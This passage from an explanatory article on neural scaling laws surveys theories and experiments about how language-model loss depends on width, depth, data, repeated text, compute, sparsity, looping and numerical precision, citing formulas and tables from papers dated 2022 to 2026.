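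Changing the rate would require networks that use their layers differently. Liu considers an optimistic case in which layers compose so efficiently that a fixed depth is enough. Only the width term would then shrink as the network grows, N would grow as m², and the loss would fall as N^(−1/2).

The constants seem to differ between model families, but the difference is not well measured. Liu and Gore found a best ratio of 37 ± 7 for Pythia and 64 ± 6 for Chinchilla. The Pythia estimate comes from fitting three constants to only six models.

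### A theory of in-context regression

Another theory gives width and depth separate terms, but its exponents depend on the data. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed a transformer simple enough to solve mathematically. Each prompt contains example inputs and outputs of a linear rule, and the rule changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the output for a new input, without changing its weights. It has no feed-forward networks, and its attention is linear, meaning it omits the softmax that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into proportions.

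In effect, each layer of this model performs one step of gradient descent, improving its estimate of the rule. Whether extra layers help depends on how the inputs vary across prompts. If they vary in the same pattern in every prompt, the model can learn the pattern during training and correct for it in one step. With enough examples in the prompt, one layer then does as well as many, though this solution fails if the pattern later changes. If the pattern rotates at random from one prompt to the next, the model cannot memorise it and needs several steps to approach the answer. Depth then helps no matter how many examples the prompt contains.

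For rotating patterns, the part of the loss due to model size is

c_m/m^(νβ) + c_ℓ/ℓ^β.

Here ν measures how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from their most variable direction to their least, and β measures how strongly the rule depends on the most variable directions. The loss also has terms for training time and the number of examples. Balancing the width and depth terms gives ℓ ∝ m^ν, so the best ratio of width to depth is constant only if ν = 1. If ν = 2, a network twice as wide should be four times as deep. Since the number of parameters N grows as m²ℓ, the loss at the best shape falls as N^(−νβ/(2+ν)). This equals N^(−1/3) when ν and β are both 1, the case that corresponds to Liu and Gore's exponents.

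The theory supports treating width and depth separately, since increasing only one of them eventually stops helping. But it gives no reason to expect the same exponents for every kind of data. Its setting is also very different from language modelling. Bordelon and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is that it covers only linear tasks and linear attention, although depth also helped in their small experiments with ordinary attention. Their result gives the power law for each resource when all the others are unlimited, so the terms may not simply add when several resources are scarce at once.

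### Cross terms and a shortage of shapes

The formula from Liu and colleagues at MIT also adds separate terms for width and depth. But the layers in a narrow network have poorer representations to work with, so the benefit of extra depth probably depends on width. Liu and colleagues leave out the cross terms that would capture this dependence because they expect them to shrink faster than the main terms as networks grow. That is reasonable for large models, but less so for the small ones included in their fits.

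As an illustration, if the cross term were the product of the width and depth terms, it would be only 0.02 nats for the best shape in the table above. For a network with 8 layers of width 512, it would be 0.28 nats, compared with 0.37 for the depth term. Leaving out a term of that size could distort both exponents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the sum from first principles, and that interactions between width, depth and data need more study, especially in small models.

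The Chinchilla runs also include too few model shapes to separate the width and depth terms well. Depth ℓ in these models rises with width m, roughly as m^0.67. If every model followed that trend exactly, a depth term of 1/ℓ would be proportional to 1/m^0.67, and the fit would have to distinguish two similar powers of width. Only the models that depart from the trend provide direct evidence about depth.

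Farseer, another model family that Liu and Gore analysed, has width exactly proportional to depth, so its losses cannot show the separate effects of the two. The fitted exponent for N was 0.30 ± 0.01, slightly below the predicted 1/3, but a theory based on parameter count alone could fit the losses just as well.

Varying shape while holding N fixed avoids this problem. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* with 152 shapes of up to 50 million parameters. They found that the best depth grew as about N^0.46, faster than the N^(1/3) that a constant ratio of width to depth implies.

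## The view that data or training steps matter most

According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, Gopher would have gained more from longer training than from more parameters. Even an infinitely large network could have lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, while unlimited data could have lowered it by 0.13.

Raising D in that formula adds both new text and more training steps. People who hold that data drives the loss make at least three claims. One is that the amount of distinct text limits the loss. Another is that the statistical structure of the text determines the exponents, including the exponent for parameters. A third is that the loss depends on the number of training steps, and that new text helps mainly because each step normally uses some. These claims can conflict. If only steps matter, for instance, a laboratory that runs out of text can reuse what it has, which contradicts the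 first claim.

### Power laws that start in the data

Many theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. They assume that the share of predictions that need the kth most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), and that networks learn the most common skills first.

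A network with n skills still does badly on predictions that need any of the others. The share of such predictions is proportional to

(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + … ≈ n^−α/α.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and so

L − E ∝ N^−α.

The loss from dropped features under weak superposition comes from the same sum.

Suppose a network has to see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. A dataset of D tokens contains about D × n^−(α+1) examples of the nth skill, so the rarest skill the network can learn has n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)). The excess loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent for training steps is the same if rarer skills take proportionally more steps to learn. On this theory, the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent.

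Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss fell smoothly, in line with the predicted exponents of 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data and steps.

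The theory fits language models less well. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the exponent for N is 0.348, from which the theory predicts 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. DeepMind's original constants came closer, with 0.25 predicted and 0.28 fitted. For steps, the 2020 law has an exponent of 0.76, while the theory predicts 0.07. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the skill model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for steps.

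Michaud and colleagues also looked for skills in Pythia models by grouping predictions that had similar gradients. They tentatively found that the frequencies of the groups matched an exponent of 0.083, which they had measured from the losses of six Pythia models. But that exponent describes the total loss, and subtracting the irreducible loss E nearly doubles the exponent. The loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes rather than just one, so most predictions seem to depend on many skills.

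The theory has to assume that skill frequencies follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives this power law from a percolation model, in which data points form clusters of very different sizes and each cluster acts as a skill. In this model, networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

Spectral theories apply the same sum to directions of variation in the data instead of skills. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) generate inputs that vary a lot in a few directions and less and less in the rest. The spectrum is the list of these variances from largest to smallest, and the ith is proportional to i^−(1+α). Their model computes N fixed, random features of each input and learns only how to combine them linearly. With enough data, it captures roughly the N most variable directions. The error comes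 from the remaining directions, whose total variance is again proportional to N^−α.

The number of examples has the same effect as the number of features. Each new example lets the model learn about one more direction, which takes one more parameter to store. Data and parameters should therefore grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

Non-linear features matter in this theory because they extend the spectrum. An image with 1,000 pixels has only 1,000 directions of variation, but non-linear functions of those pixels can continue the spectrum's power law well beyond the thousandth. That power law still ends eventually, so the loss should stop following a power law once N or D exceeds the number of underlying variables that generate the data. Nobody had yet seen this in language models when Maloney and colleagues wrote. The exponent should also differ between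 datasets with different spectra. The theory's main weakness is that its features are random, whereas a transformer learns its own.

### Predicting the exponent from text

These theories are hard to test on language because nobody knows how to list the skills that text requires. Cagnetta and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from quantities they can measure. In their theory, more training text helps because it lets a model use words from further back.

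Tokens that are close together are strongly correlated, and the correlation fades with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla form.) A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text. With D tokens, the noise is proportional to D^(−1/2). The longest useful distance n* is therefore the one at which

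n*^−β = D^(−1/2), or n* = D^(1/(2β)),

leaving out constants. The part of the uncertainty about the next token that longer contexts can still remove shrinks as n^−γ. Putting n* into this expression gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

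| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes 2^1.76, or about 3.4, times as much text, and it removes about 20% of the excess loss.

They then trained transformers on different amounts of each text, with networks and computing budgets large enough that only data limited the loss. The loss fell at about the predicted rate on both datasets, although the team had not adjusted the prediction to fit these curves. A stricter test used the loss at each context length separately. These curves looked very different, but they fell onto a single curve once the team rescaled the amount of data by n^(2β) and the loss by n^γ.

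The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach, so the length of that context limits its performance. The team confirmed that this learning is fast enough for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, which would then have smaller exponents.

The evidence is strong for these two datasets but covers only short distances. Even with the most data, the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas current models read 100,000 or more. The correlations in WikiText also follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. There are far too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so the team estimated it from the losses of trained models. Quite different kinds of model gave similar values, which makes it more plausible that γ is a property of the text.

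Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, which is that the analysis ignores irreducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues included it in their derivation but fitted γ to the total uncertainty. If the predicted and measured exponents both describe the total loss, they can agree and still be too small. They also can't be compared with Chinchilla's 0.366, which describes the loss above the irreducible loss, E.

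### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether scaling laws require a power law in the data. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which every pair of points was equally likely to be linked. Each point is a token, and the next token is always a random neighbour of the current one. Neither the token frequencies nor the correlations between tokens follow a power law.

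The reducible part of the loss still fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Power laws fitted better than exponential curves, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller for parameters and 24 times smaller for data.

A power law in dataset size D is less surprising than it sounds, because even a program that only counted how often each token followed each other token would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, from sampling noise alone. The loss can therefore follow a power law even if the data contain none. A theory of language models has to explain why their exponents are so much smaller than 1.

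Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on increasingly simple imitations of language. They generated the text with language models of four, two and one layers, and finally with a table of which token tends to follow which. As the text became simpler, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The structure of the text therefore seems to affect how fast loss falls with model size. But the data exponent hardly changed when long-range structure disappeared, which is difficult to reconcile with Cagnetta and colleagues' theory that this structure sets the exponent. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, since Barkeshli and colleagues used every token once and subtracted the irreducible loss.

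### Why training may slow down whatever the data

Some of the researchers behind the width and depth theory also have a theory of training time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, argue that the data term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the next token into probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so it can be close to 1 only if the token's score is well above all the others.

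Suppose a network already ranks the tokens correctly and training only has to increase its confidence. Let s be the scale of its scores, and let the gap between the two highest scores be s × g, where g depends on the context. The prediction remains uncertain when this gap is below about 1, which means g is below about 1/s. If g varies continuously down to zero across contexts, the share of contexts with uncertain predictions is proportional to 1/s, and so is the excess loss.

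Training raises s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s². If τ is training time, then

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s², so s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L − E ∝ τ^(−1/3).

On this view, the excess loss falls as τ^(-1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so halving the excess loss takes eight times as much training. For a given learning-rate schedule, τ is proportional to the number of steps, and in single-pass training it is also roughly proportional to the dataset size D. This would explain a data exponent near 1/3 without any power law in the text.

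The derivation applies only when the correct predictions are peaked, with most of the probability on one or a few tokens, and while the network is confident but still much less confident than it should be. In a one-layer network trained to imitate another, Liu and colleagues found the predicted exponent of 1/3 when the target probabilities were sharply peaked, and a much faster, nearly exponential fall in loss when they were flat. Adding power laws to the data did not change the exponent.

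To check the theory on language models, they measured the loss of Pythia models at training checkpoints. For each model, they fitted a power law in τ plus a constant for the loss that training cannot remove. The exponents were all close to 1/3, and after subtracting the constants, the curves for models of different sizes coincided. OLMo, another openly released model family, gave similar results. The Chinchilla estimates for data, 0.28 in the original fit and 0.366 in the refit, fall on either side of 1/3.

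One measurement did not match the simple derivation. The scale of Pythia's output scores grew at about the predicted rate early on and then stopped, while the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues first suggested that the weights were still improving by changing direction instead of growing.

In September 2026, the follow-up by Liu and colleagues proposed attention, which also uses softmax, as a different bottleneck. Many attention heads in later layers concentrate on very few tokens, and the scores in some of these heads kept growing at close to the predicted rate late in training.

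The output layer can't be the only bottleneck. In one test, a 160-million-parameter model was trained to match another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. Its output scores soon stopped growing, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing, and the loss still had a slow tail with an exponent near 1/3.

The agreement in Pythia and OLMo is good evidence for the exponent but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers have already moved the proposed bottleneck from one part of the network to another without changing the predicted exponent. Each fit also includes a free constant, which can shift the exponent. The theory does not explain the 2020 exponent of 0.76 for steps, although that value is based on steps adjusted for batch size and comes mostly from the middle of runs.

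### Predictions that separate the theories

| Change | Skill and spectral theories | Cagnetta and colleagues | Cube-root law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on text with different statistics | Exponents for parameters and data change | Exponent for data changes with γ/(2β) | Exponent for training time stays at 1/3 if predictions are peaked |
| Reuse the same text many times | No new rare skills or directions to learn | No new correlations stand out from the noise | Loss keeps falling while batches give good estimates of the gradient |
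| Make attention less concentrated | Exponents stay the same if the network learns the same features | Exponent stays the same if the model still learns quickly within its reach | Loss may fall faster |

It is unclear from existing measurements whether the data exponent depends on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions for TinyStories and WikiText differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. In the experiments with simplified language, the data exponent was stable, as it would be under a universal law, but it was near 1/2, not 1/3. A better test would be to train the same model on several kinds of text with very different γ and β, using each token once, and subtract the irreducible loss the same way each time.

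The theories may also describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues trained on limited text until more training no longer helped, so their exponent applies to the number of unique tokens. The cube-root law describes a run that always has new text but has not finished learning. Both theories could be right, with the loss depending on whichever limit is tighter.

### What repeated text is worth

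Repeating text adds training steps without adding new text, so it can separate the effect of steps from the effect of data. Liu concludes from the cube-root law that laboratories need more training steps, not necessarily more data, provided the text is varied and good enough for each batch to give an accurate gradient.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested how far repetition can go. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, or passes over the text. For each run, they worked out how many new tokens would have given the same loss. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. More repetition steadily lowered the average value of the repeated tokens, which fell to half that of new ones after about

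2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D includes the repeats. That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

The loss added by repeating text, compared with using new text throughout, depended only on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. For a model with 300 million parameters, including embeddings, four epochs on 6 billion tokens add about 0.003 bits per byte of text, while four epochs on 600 million tokens add 0.031.

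The ratio of unique text to model size explains why larger models sometimes seem to tolerate less repetition. When Chai and Xiong fixed the unique text at 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs barely changed.

With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, within the range they tested, extra compute raises the loss whether it goes into a larger model or more epochs. The amount of unique text then limits how much adding parameters or training steps can help.

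Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to a billion parameters. An earlier formula, published by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, gave each repeat less value than the last. It could describe repetition becoming useless but not repetition doing harm. Lovelace and colleagues kept the Chinchilla form and added a penalty, which in its simplest version is

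P × r × N/U,

where r is the number of extra epochs, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens still lower the data term, but they also cause overfitting, and more so in larger models.

They tested a more detailed version of this formula by training models of the sizes it gave. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, it gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The ordinary Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. The larger model's loss was 0.14 nats lower.

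The two 2026 studies disagree about where the limit lies. For the same amount of unique text, Lovelace and colleagues' model was 13 times larger than the size at which Chai and Xiong's formula stops predicting improvement. The studies used different text and training settings, and the settings have a large effect. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

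Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, pushed this further. They allowed only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had chosen the best number of epochs for each. With weight decay up to about 30 times the usual strength, the loss instead fell steadily with size:

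L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions. By this formula, replacing the 1.4-billion-parameter model with an infinitely large one would lower the loss by less than 0.04 nats. (The fit has three constants and only four model sizes, so the exponent is uncertain.)

The limit of 3.43 is specific to this way of training. Kim and colleagues also trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their output scores. Three models together achieved a loss below 3.43, and with retuned settings the estimated limit for a very large group was 3.27. When both the number of models and the size of each could grow, they estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. Unique text clearly limits the loss, but a training method that uses the text better can lower that limit.

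The skill theory offers one explanation. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating a text adds no rare skills to it. The number of skills a model learns therefore depends jointly on its size and the amount of unique text, so a larger model helps less when text is scarce, as in the Kaplan form.

These results only partly support the cube-root law. A second epoch helps almost as much as new text, so some of the benefit usually credited to data does come from extra steps. But after several more epochs, training increasingly fits the model to that particular text instead of improving its predictions of text in general, so Liu's condition about gradient quality fails.

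How training text is repeated also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong held the numbers of parameters, unique tokens and epochs fixed and found that training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. A formula that uses only N, D and the number of steps cannot capture that difference.

Repetition can be more useful after the main training run. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many epochs on a few examples of long, worked reasoning with one epoch on many examples, using the same number of steps. Repetition could work better even when more examples were available. For the model Olmo3-7B, repeating 200 examples also lowered its MMLU score less. This supports the view that steps matter in fine-tuning, but a model already trained on trillions of tokens has much less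 to learn from each new example than an untrained one.

### The same amount of different text

The number of tokens also doesn't show what the text is about. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on others and on test questions. The models included Llama transformers and Mamba models, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory instead of using attention.

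Changing the training text shifted these relationships substantially. Changing the architecture or tokeniser usually made little difference, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings made almost none. If a Llama and a Mamba model train on the same text and reach the same loss on it, their losses on other tasks will therefore be similar.

That is strong evidence that the choice of text determines how well a model with a given loss performs elsewhere, but not that it determines how fast loss falls with N, D or compute. Two architectures can lie on the same curve relating loss to performance elsewhere even if one needs ten times as much compute to reach a given point on it. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers shows that architecture can greatly change how much compute is needed.

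Clean scaling laws hold for a fixed data distribution, meaning that the training text stays the same kind of text as it grows and the test text matches it. Lower loss on such text does not necessarily bring equal progress on the tasks people care about. Ordinary web pages contain very little advanced mathematics, so a model can become much better at predicting them while its mathematics improves slowly. A smaller model trained on math-rich text may learn the same mathematical skills much sooner.

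Fitting scaling laws to models released over several years is risky because developers have usually improved their text while adding more of it. If the formula contains only N and D, the gains from better text will look like gains from more tokens or parameters.

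## The view that compute is what matters

A laboratory planning a training run usually starts from how many chips it has and for how long. That sets the compute, C, which is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed C, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. People who hold that compute drives the loss claim that the size of the compute budget determines the loss, provided the laboratory divides it sensibly between parameters and tokens. They can still accept that model size and data matter.

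### The compute-optimal frontier

The compute-optimal frontier is the curve of the lowest losses that each budget can reach, and its shape follows from the Chinchilla form. At the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting the first into A/N^α and the second into B/D^β gives the same power of C both times, so

L − E ∝ C^(−α_C), where α_C = αβ/(α+β).

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reports this exponent as 0.178 with the refitted constants and 0.155 with DeepMind's original ones. It is smaller than either α or β because the added compute has to cover increases in both parameters and tokens. With the refitted constants, halving the size term takes 7.3 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes 6.6 times the tokens. Halving the whole excess loss therefore takes 49 times the compute.

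The 2020 exponent of 0.050 looks much worse because it describes the total loss, L. Along the frontier, the slope of that loss is 0.178 × (L − E)/L, which shrinks as L approaches E.

| Compute, in petaflop-days | Loss by the 2020 law | Loss on the Chinchilla frontier | Slope of the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.57 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 2.15 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.96 | 0.013 |
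| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 0.006 |

The two studies used different text and counted compute differently, so small gaps between the columns are not meaningful. At 1 petaflop-day, the frontier has almost exactly the slope that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Their largest runs used about 14 petaflop-days, so a straight line described their own range well, but it fails when extended a thousandfold.

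Kaplan and colleagues illustrated how the line might bend by imagining a random string of tokens appended to every training text. No model can predict the string, so it adds a constant to the loss. The distance above that constant then measures progress better than the loss itself, and even a small reduction in that distance might be a large improvement in quality.

### How far compute alone predicts the loss

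The frontier covers only models with the best split between N and D. Many laboratories deliberately train smaller models on more text, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. To see what this does to the scaling law, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Writing M for D/N and giving N and D the same exponent α, they turned the Chinchilla form into

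L = E + (aM^(α/2) + bM^(−α/2)) × C^(−α/2),

where a and b are constants. Models with the same M lie on a straight line when one plots the reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes. Changing M shifts the line without tilting it, and the experiments showed these parallel lines on three different text collections.

Compute therefore does not determine the loss by itself, but a moderately bad split between parameters and data raises the loss only slightly. If α is 0.356 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 80 tokens per parameter has an excess loss 3% above the frontier, and matching the frontier would take 18% more compute. At 640 tokens per parameter, the excess loss is 20% above the frontier, and matching it would take 2.7 times the compute.

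That is a good argument for using compute to summarize ordinary transformers. It is weaker as an argument about causes, because an ordinary transformer cannot gain parameters without also doing more operations per token. In the standard 2020 runs, every model processed the same number of tokens, so parameters (N) and compute (C) rose in exact proportion. In some other architectures, parameter count and operations per token can vary separately.

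### Parameters that most tokens never use

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the experts, so adding experts increases the number of parameters but adds almost no compute. If compute alone mattered, adding experts would not improve the model.

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each. They started from six sizes of ordinary transformer and put between 2 and 512 experts in half of the feed-forward layers, with each token using one expert per layer. Adding experts lowered the loss at every size. One of their three methods for choosing experts followed a fixed rule instead of being learned. It divided the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and used the remainder to pick the expert, and it still improved on the ordinary models.

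Clark and colleagues described the results with

ln L = a ln N + b ln n + c ln N ln n + d,

where N is the number of parameters a token uses and n is the number of experts. (Their full formula also makes the benefit level off at very large n.) The slope with respect to ln n is b + c ln N. Since b was negative and c positive, experts helped less as models grew. Leaving out the c term gave some predictions that were wrong by more than 0.2.

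That decline may have come from the experimental set-up. According to *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues attributed it partly to training every model on the same number of tokens and using experts of a fixed size. When they trained for longer and used smaller, more numerous experts, they found an advantage at every budget.

Abnar and colleagues at Apple tested whether, at a fixed training budget, it is better to have more parameters or more operations per token. They varied the sparsity, which is the share of experts not used for each token, from zero to 98%, at budgets between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ operations. When total size could vary, more sparsity meant lower loss at every budget. The best model had more parameters in total but used fewer for each token, which left enough compute to train on more text.

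The answer changed when the total number of parameters was fixed. More sparsity then only reduces the operations per token, and the loss was lowest at an intermediate level of sparsity. But for models up to about 500 million parameters, having no sparsity was best at most budgets, so operations per token also help lower the loss.

A newer law lets one put a number on the gain at equal compute. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, define sparsity S as the share of all parameters that a token does not use, and fit

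L = a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/[(1−S)^δ N_tot^γ G^η] + e.

N_tot is the total number of parameters, and G is how many experts the designers would get by cutting up one ordinary feed-forward network. The third and fourth terms are penalties for sparsity, and the fourth is smaller in large models and in models with finely divided experts. The models behind the fit, from Amazon, used 104 million to 2.7 billion parameters per token and stored up to 79 billion. For 10²⁰ operations and G = 4, the published constants give these best choices:

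| | Half the parameters idle | 95% idle |
|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 0.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 0.3 billion | 0.15 billion |
| Training tokens | 57 billion | 111 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.07 | 1.92 |

The sparser model's loss is about 0.15 nats lower for the same compute. By the same formula, the denser model would need four times the compute to match it. The extra stored parameters lower the loss by 0.16 and the extra text lowers it by 0.07, while the sparsity penalties raise it by 0.08. The total is more trustworthy than this breakdown, because Sarkar and colleagues found that quite different combinations of constants fit almost equally well.

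The best model can depend on whether the compute budget is set in operations or chip-hours. When only operations were counted, the highest sparsity tested was always best. But sparse models spend more time moving data between chips. On a cluster of 512 processors, each useful operation took 1.7 times as long at the highest sparsity as at the lowest. For a smaller cluster with a five-day limit, a more moderate sparsity gave a predicted loss 0.031 nats below that of the sparsest design.

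Another measure of the advantage is how many times as much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated this ratio, which they call the efficiency leverage, from over 300 models. It grew as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget rose. As a check, the Ant Group team trained a model that stores 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token. On the same trillion tokens, it reached a slightly lower loss than an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, using less than a seventh of the compute.

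If leverage grows with compute, the two kinds of model have different exponents. Suppose loss falls as C^−p for ordinary models and as C^−q for mixtures of experts. An ordinary model then needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a mixture trained with compute C, so the leverage is proportional to C^(q/p − 1), which is constant only if p = q. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants and not its exponents. This matters because an advantage measured in small runs carries over unchanged to large ones only if the exponents are the same.

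Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. In experiments by Abnar and colleagues, models with the same loss did about equally well on most tasks whatever their sparsity, but denser ones did better at reading comprehension. The researchers suspect these tasks need more operations per token, though they did not test this separately. Letting models write out their reasoning, which adds operations, helped mixtures of experts more than ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters.

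### Parameters used several times

Looped models, by contrast, do more operations without storing more parameters, because they send each token's vector through the same block of layers several times. The recurrent transformers that Kaplan and colleagues trained are looped models. They performed slightly better than ordinary transformers per parameter and slightly worse per operation.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) measures how far reusing layers makes up for having fewer parameters. It compares an ordinary 20-layer model with one that has two layers at the start, four in the middle that run four times, and two at the end. Each token passes through 20 layers in both models, so a training step takes about the same compute. If the ordinary model has 1 billion parameters, the looped one has about 410 million, and the paper's fitted law predicts that it performs like an ordinary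 model with 580 million.

These figures match the 2020 pattern. Looping makes the stored parameters worth about 40% more, but using the extra operations for new parameters would have helped more. If the layers outside the loop are counted at their actual size, running the middle block four times is worth slightly less than having two separate blocks. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and equal data, the looped model's loss would be about 0.055 nats below that of an ordinary 410-million-parameter model and 0.075 nats above that of the ordinary billion-parameter model.

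More passes bring less and less. In *Truncate or Not?* (2026), the effective size of a model with T passes is its ordinary size multiplied by

exp[c(1 − T^−k)],

where c and k are positive constants. One pass gives a factor of 1, and no number of passes can give more than e^c. The formula applies when training sends the error signal back through every pass. To save compute, designers often send it back through only the last few. The loss is then higher, and from the same starting point, doubling the passes that receive the error signal adds more effective parameters than doubling the total number of passes.

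That saving changes the compute formula, because a pass without an error signal uses only the two forward operations per parameter. *Parcae* (2026) therefore counts training compute as (2N₁ + 6N₂)D, where N₁ is the number of parameters in passes without an error signal and N₂ the number in passes with one. Both numbers count a parameter again each time it is reused. *Parcae* calls these counts effective parameters too, but they measure how much compute a loop uses, whereas the effective sizes above measure how much the loop helps.

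*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies models that combine the two ideas. At a fixed number of parameters, looping improves the model by using more compute. At fixed compute, sparsity improves it by using more parameters. One example of each kind shows how far the two counts can be from a model's worth:

| | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token, with repeats | Equivalent ordinary model |
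|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (Tian and colleagues) | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | about 6.1 billion |
| Looped four times (*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*) | 0.41 billion | about 1 billion | 0.58 billion |

In both cases the equivalent size lies between the two counts. A prediction based only on stored parameters would therefore overestimate the mixture of experts and underestimate the looped model, while one based only on operations would do the opposite.

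### Fewer bits per parameter

A count of operations also hides how precise each operation is. Laboratories long trained with 16-bit numbers, but chips can multiply 8-bit numbers roughly twice as fast. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treated lower precision as a loss of parameters. For weights stored with P bits, they replaced N in the Chinchilla form with

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/k)),

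where k is a fitted constant. If 4-bit weights cut the effective number of parameters by 20%, for example, 8-bit weights cut it by only 4%, because doubling P squares the missing share. Rounding the vectors that pass between layers has a similar effect, and the losses multiply.

Lower-precision operations cost less, so a laboratory can train a larger model on the same budget, which can make up for some of the lost precision. Kumar and colleagues estimated from 465 training runs that 7 or 8 bits would be best if N, D and precision could be chosen together. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) later put the best compromise between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of budgets.

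Kumar and colleagues found that rounding the weights only after training does more damage to a model that has seen more text, and that past some point, further training makes the rounded model worse. Two models with the same N, D and C can therefore have different losses, depending on when their weights are rounded.

### The same compute buys more over time

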